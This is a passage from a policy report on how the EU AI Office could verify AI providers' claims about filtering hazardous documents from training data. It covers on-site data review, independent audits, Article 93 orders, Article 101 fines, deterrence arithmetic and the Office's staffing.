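American copyright law also gives providers conflicting guidance on whether to keep training data. In another 2025 post, ChatGPT Is Eating the World compares two judges' approaches. One faulted Anthropic for permanently storing datasets in a general library. The other ruled that OpenAI's deletion of its two datasets could be evidence of wilful infringement. A provider's lawyers might therefore recommend either keeping or deleting the data, and neither judge considered whether a safety regulator would need it.

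A provider could keep useful evidence without keeping every removed document. For each one, it could store the web address or source, a hash, the classifier's score and the date. At 200 bytes each, 10.1 million entries would take about two gigabytes. The Office could later download some of the pages again and use the hashes to confirm that the text had not changed. The provider could also keep 10,000 randomly chosen removed documents in secure storage, enough for the recall estimate. It would have to choose them before training ends, so the Office would have to ask early.

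### Review at the provider's premises

The copyright cases against OpenAI are the best-documented example of outsiders searching a large developer's training data. According to Futurism, OpenAI first let an outside party view this data under an agreement with a group of authors. The authors' representatives had to work in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access.

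The news publishers used a similar arrangement, and the joint letter gives both sides' accounts of it. By the start of November 2024, their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the search. They had found millions of the publishers' works in the data and said they were "nowhere near done". They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, searches that OpenAI shut down, and software that it refused to install.

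OpenAI blamed the publishers' consultants for overwhelming the file system with badly constructed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the computer's resources properly. It had built a powerful virtual machine for the inspection, organised hundreds of terabytes of data and installed hundreds of software tools. It also said this kind of search had no precedent.

Later that month, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself, according to News Plaintiffs.

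The publishers knew the exact text of the articles they were looking for. The AI Office would face a harder task, because its experts would be searching for hazardous documents they had never seen. To avoid the same disputes, the Office could agree on the software and computing power in advance and test its searches on a small copy of the data. It should also store the results where the provider's engineers cannot delete them. If the provider keeps control of the machine, the experts can include documents with known answers in each search to confirm that the search runs on the full data.

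### Independent auditors

Outside auditors could do some of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan, with four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. It suggests that auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement, or use AI tools to summarise information too sensitive to share. The plan covers safety in general, but access to training data is one of the main differences between the levels.

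| Level | Access to training data and records | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The company's statements about its training | $300,000–$600,000 | January 2026 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Subsets of the data and samples of training logs | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Undisclosed training runs, problems outside the sample |
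| 3, high | Training data and detailed logs with proof of their origin | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Training data, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Completely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are rough estimates, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

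If auditors drew random documents and had biologists read them, the audit would be roughly at level 2, where auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could estimate how many hazardous documents remain in the data they see, but they could miss a dataset that the company hid. To establish that the company trained the model on the declared data, they would need the logs and authority of level 3.

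Auditors could also lose their independence if the companies they examine choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and at level 3 they would require someone else to pay. The AI Office could avoid the problem by appointing its own experts. If a provider hires the auditor, the result would count as verification only if the auditor chose the documents and the second classifier.

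Political support for audits grew in the United States during 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers plans from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require third-party reviews. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that AI companies agreed with the White House in early December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Safety auditors do not necessarily examine training data, so the agreement may do little to help check filters.

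The supply of auditors is also uncertain. AVERI, which Brundage launched to promote audits, plans to run pilot projects but does not intend to become an auditor itself (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That problem should affect a data audit less, because the pretraining data of a finished model does not change.

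### How medicines regulators use raw data

Medicines regulators already check companies' claims against raw data. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2022) documents one case, involving Synchron Research Services, a contract research company in Ahmedabad, India. Synchron ran studies comparing how much of a drug reaches the blood over time from a generic medicine and from the original. Regulators rely on such studies to approve generics without repeating all the original trials.

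EU inspections in 2005 and 2009 raised concerns about Synchron's data, but regulators treated the problems as isolated and rejected only the affected studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the company in 2019 and also analysed data from multiple studies. It found several pairs of people whose blood measurements followed overlapping curves, which is suspicious because people absorb and clear drugs differently. In 2021 the FDA concluded that Synchron was responsible for creating false data and that companies would have to repeat all its studies.

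Five EU countries then asked the agency to review the medicines that depended on Synchron's work. Some manufacturers defended their products by citing earlier inspections with good results, and some sent a letter in which Synchron vouched for its own studies. The agency's committee was not persuaded and described the problems as "either difficult to identify or not possible to detect during an inspection". It recommended keeping medicines on the market if reliable data from elsewhere supported them, and suspending the others unless a country considered them critical.

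The AI Office could look for similar patterns in filtering records. A filter should remove different shares of a news archive, a web crawl and a collection of biology papers. If the logs for two very different datasets showed identical removal rates for every topic, someone may have copied one log from the other. An official who read each log separately would probably miss this, just as inspectors who looked at one Synchron study at a time could treat each problem as isolated.

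The committee also had an advantage that the AI Office lacks. Approval of a generic medicine depended on convincing data, so the manufacturers had to supply more when the committee rejected Synchron's. A manufacturer could commission a new study even years later, because it could still give the medicine to volunteers and measure their blood. But if a model provider has deleted its training data, nobody can repeat the search.

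## Orders, fines and staff behind the checks

If a check contradicts a filtering claim, or is impossible because the provider has deleted the data, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to order the provider to act. It can also fine the provider under Article 101, but only if it can prove a fault. Its ability to do either depends partly on how many qualified staff it has.

### Orders under Article 93

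The text in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Article 53 on documentation and Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
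- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it

The article calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

The Commission can use the first kind of order to tell a provider to correct a technical file that misdescribes a filter. It does not cover the Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risks, where a weak filter matters most. To order better safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model. Its right to evaluate clearly covers the finished model but perhaps not the training data, so the concern that justifies the order would usually have to come from what the model can do. If a model explains a dangerous laboratory method, the Commission could order safeguards without settling whether the provider's claim about its filter was true.

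An order cannot fix the filtering of an existing model, because filtering happens before training. The provider would have to train a new model or add other protections, such as unlearning or closer monitoring of users. The third kind of measure, which includes withdrawal and recall, has no condition of its own, but a withdrawal would probably be disproportionate if the only fault was a bad description. A recall would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

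Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

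The Office could use commitments to secure steps that it has no clear power to order. A provider might promise, for example, to keep a random sample of the documents that its next filter removes and to let outside biologists read them. But the article covers only commitments to "implement mitigation measures", so the Commission would have to treat the record-keeping as part of the filter. If it accepted such a commitment, it might never establish whether the original claim was false.

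### Fines under Article 101

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider on four grounds if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Ground | Example involving a filter |
|---|---|
| Breaking a duty in the Act | The technical file leaves out the filter, or the safeguards do not adequately reduce a systemic risk |
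| Not answering an Article 91 request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The provider says its filter scanned every dataset, but it skipped one |
| Not carrying out a measure requested under Article 93 | The provider leaves its technical file uncorrected |
| Not giving access for an evaluation | The provider withholds the model's weights after the Commission has requested them |

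The second ground does not depend on how safe the model is, so the Commission can fine even a provider with excellent safeguards for a false answer about its filter. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, makes the same point about refused requests and blocked evaluations in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider that truthfully admits its filter missed half the hazardous documents has given correct information, so the Commission could fine it only by showing that it broke another duty, for instance because its safeguards as a whole fall short of Article 55.

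Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access, but Article 101 doesn't include it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a similar figure appears in Article 99, for false information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems. A provider therefore cannot count on a lower maximum fine for hiding a problem than for having one.

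The Commission has pursued failures to answer requests for information under another EU law. In a case about foreign subsidies, it reached a preliminary view that the online retailer Temu had not complied with several such requests, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The Commission had also carried out an unannounced inspection in that case, which Articles 91 and 92 do not allow it to do to a model provider.

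The amount of a fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of commitments made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up until a company complies, but the only power it lists is to impose fines. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could make a provider pay for each day that it withholds a filter's logs.

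### How a case proceeds

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure from initial suspicion to fine. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it formally opens a case, so officials can collect a filter's records first.

The Commission can also order interim measures before opening a case if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that the Act does not allow this. Timing is also a difficulty, because the Office may receive the full account of a filter up to 15 business days after release.

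After opening a case and reaching preliminary findings, the Commission must send the findings to the provider and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence such as logs, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, apart from the Commission's internal papers, but must not share its contents with the provider. If the file contained the questions that officials used to test the model, the provider's engineers would not see them.

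Under these rules, if an engineer leaks a copy of a classifier's log to the Office and the findings cite that copy, the provider may be able to work out who leaked it. Officials could avoid this by requesting the same log from the provider and citing the provider's version.

The Commission closes the case if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the systemic risks change significantly, or if the decision to close it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can therefore reopen a case it closed because of a false log if it later discovers that the log was false.

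The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, starts the five years again, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count. The filter's logs and the removed documents may be lost long before the time limit expires.

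### A filter that skipped an archive

The imaginary provider's filter, described earlier, scanned the web crawl but skipped a licensed journal archive, leaving 24,000 hazardous documents in the data. Suppose the provider tells the Office that the filter scanned everything and left only 5,000.

The ground for a fine depends on where the provider made the statement.

| Where the statement appears | Likely ground | What the Commission must prove, besides intent or negligence |
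|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Breach of Article 55 | The provider's risk assessment or safeguards were inadequate |
| Technical documentation | Breach of Article 53; misleading information if sent in reply to a request | The file misdescribes how the provider filtered its data |
| Reply to an Article 91 request | Misleading information | The reply was incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Compliance dialogue | None that is clear | – |

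Article 101 could be read to allow fines for any misleading information, including a Model Report that the provider sent without a request. But under the European Commission's text of Article 91, a formal request should include a warning about these fines, and a provider would argue that they apply only to replies to such requests. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it is not in itself grounds for a fine. The Commission would have the simplest case if it had asked in a formal request which datasets the filter scanned.

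The Office probably could not prove the claim false from the documents providers routinely send, because they all give the provider's own account. Testing the model would not settle this either, because a model could score high in virology without having trained on the archive.

A log showing how many documents the classifier scored in each dataset would be enough, because the archive would be missing from it. It would also help to prove negligence, since the provider held a record that contradicted its answer. Officials might also want to question the engineers. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, but this power does not cover providers of general-purpose models.

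If the provider had altered the log, officials would have to rerun the filter on a sample of the archive, and the provider might refuse to let them. If it had deleted the log, officials might never prove anything.

A skipped archive is comparatively easy to prove because it is documented. An overstated recall figure would be harder to prove, because the Commission would need to have biologists read documents from the data itself and then show that the provider was negligent in trusting its own test.

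The Commission carries the burden of proof for a fine, but it does not have to credit an unproven filter when it judges whether a provider's safeguards meet Article 55. It could leave the filter out and ask whether the other safeguards are enough. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports that the EU expects companies to prove compliance in order to operate there, which fits this approach. Leaving the filter out would put the most pressure on a company that relies on it and publishes its model's weights, since that company has few other safeguards. It would also give providers a reason to keep their logs and removed documents.

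### Whether fines can replace verification

The EU insists that the AI Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of massive fines or bans, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal. On this view, officials do not need to read a provider's training data, because the threat of a fine of 3% of turnover gives the company a strong incentive to describe its filter accurately.

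The weakness of this argument is that the threat of a fine depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company gains *G* from a false claim and pays a fine *F* with probability *p*, the claim loses money on average only when *p* is greater than *G*/*F*.

The table shows the break-even probability for companies of different sizes, assuming that a false claim saves the company €20 million, perhaps by avoiding a new training run. The last row roughly corresponds to Alphabet, Google's parent company, since Christoph puts 3% of its turnover at more than €9 billion.

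| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even probability at the maximum | Break-even probability at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | None: the fine is smaller than the gain | None |
| €1 billion | €30 million | 67% | None |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 6.7% | 67% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The probability of a fine depends on several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Office formally asks about the filter, a 20% chance that it then discovers the falsehood, and a 50% chance that it proves the case and imposes a fine. The overall probability is 5%, which would deter only the largest company in the table. If searching the training data raised the chance of discovery to 80%, the probability of a fine would be 20%. That would also deter the company with €10 billion in turnover, provided it expected a fine near the maximum.

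These figures are invented, and the gain is the least certain of them. A very large company might earn €1 billion by releasing its main model a few months earlier. Its break-even probability would be 11% at the maximum fine, but a tenth of that fine would not outweigh the gain even if detection were certain. A company caught lying could also lose customers or have to withdraw the model, which would make honesty worthwhile at a lower probability of detection.

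Several things could make a fine less likely. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the Code will get more trust and others can expect more requests for information, so a signatory may face fewer questions about its filter. He also notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year. Politics may also matter. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under another law. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic appears not to have led to a fine under Article 101 by early December.

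Fines also do little about mistakes that a provider hasn't noticed. Providers can be fined for negligence, which gives them some reason to test their filters carefully but also a reason to claim less. No rule requires them to measure recall, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say only that it used a classifier and never estimated what it missed. That answer could be true, but it would leave the Office with nothing to check.

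The threat of fines is most useful for facts that a provider already has on record, such as which datasets the filter scanned. An engineer can look up the answer, a false answer is hard to excuse, and a whistleblower or a log can expose it. For recall and the residual rate, a fine could have little effect until the Office found the error.

### Staff and outside experts

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That expertise would help more with logs and secure access to data than with judging whether a virology paper is hazardous.

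Later figures are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. McNeil describes 38 additional people who would monitor AI companies from August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article from late September that puts the safety unit at about 40 people and reports that limits on staff and budget have hampered enforcement. These figures probably describe much the same group, because adding all 38 people to the earlier 40 would have brought the unit to nearly 80 by late September.

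The EU AI Office has had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written when the Office had about 125 staff, reported that it had well over 100 responsibilities and planned to hire another 35 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Reading documents would take up little of this capacity. For the imaginary provider, biologists would need about 275 hours to read the flagged documents and about 167 hours to read a sample of 10,000 removed ones at a minute each. Ten such reviews a year would take roughly 4,400 hours, or the work of fewer than three people.

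Preparing the review would probably take much more time. Officials would have to negotiate access, trace which data trained the model, build a second classifier and answer the provider's objections. The 40-person safety unit must also deal with cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and since the summer it has had to investigate the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

Outside experts could fill some of the gaps. The Commission can use contractors or members of the scientific panel, which is chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to Uuk's November newsletter. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. To check a filter, the Commission could also use experts from outside AI, since a microbiologist from a public health laboratory can judge a document without knowing how to test a model.

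### The November letter and the Commission's position

In November 2026, the open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims went to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain were behind the letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to use all its powers to follow up its requests for information, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

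The Commission has described a more gradual approach. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, a Commission official said that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, which fits its preference for starting with compliance dialogues. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules. Some politicians consider the approach too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's October newsletter.

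The letter's examples of claims to verify concern computing power and test results. The Office can already use its evaluation powers to rerun tests on a finished model, so more staff and equipment would help with those checks almost immediately. Verifying a filter would also require access to the training data and a duty on providers to keep it, and hiring more staff would not provide either.
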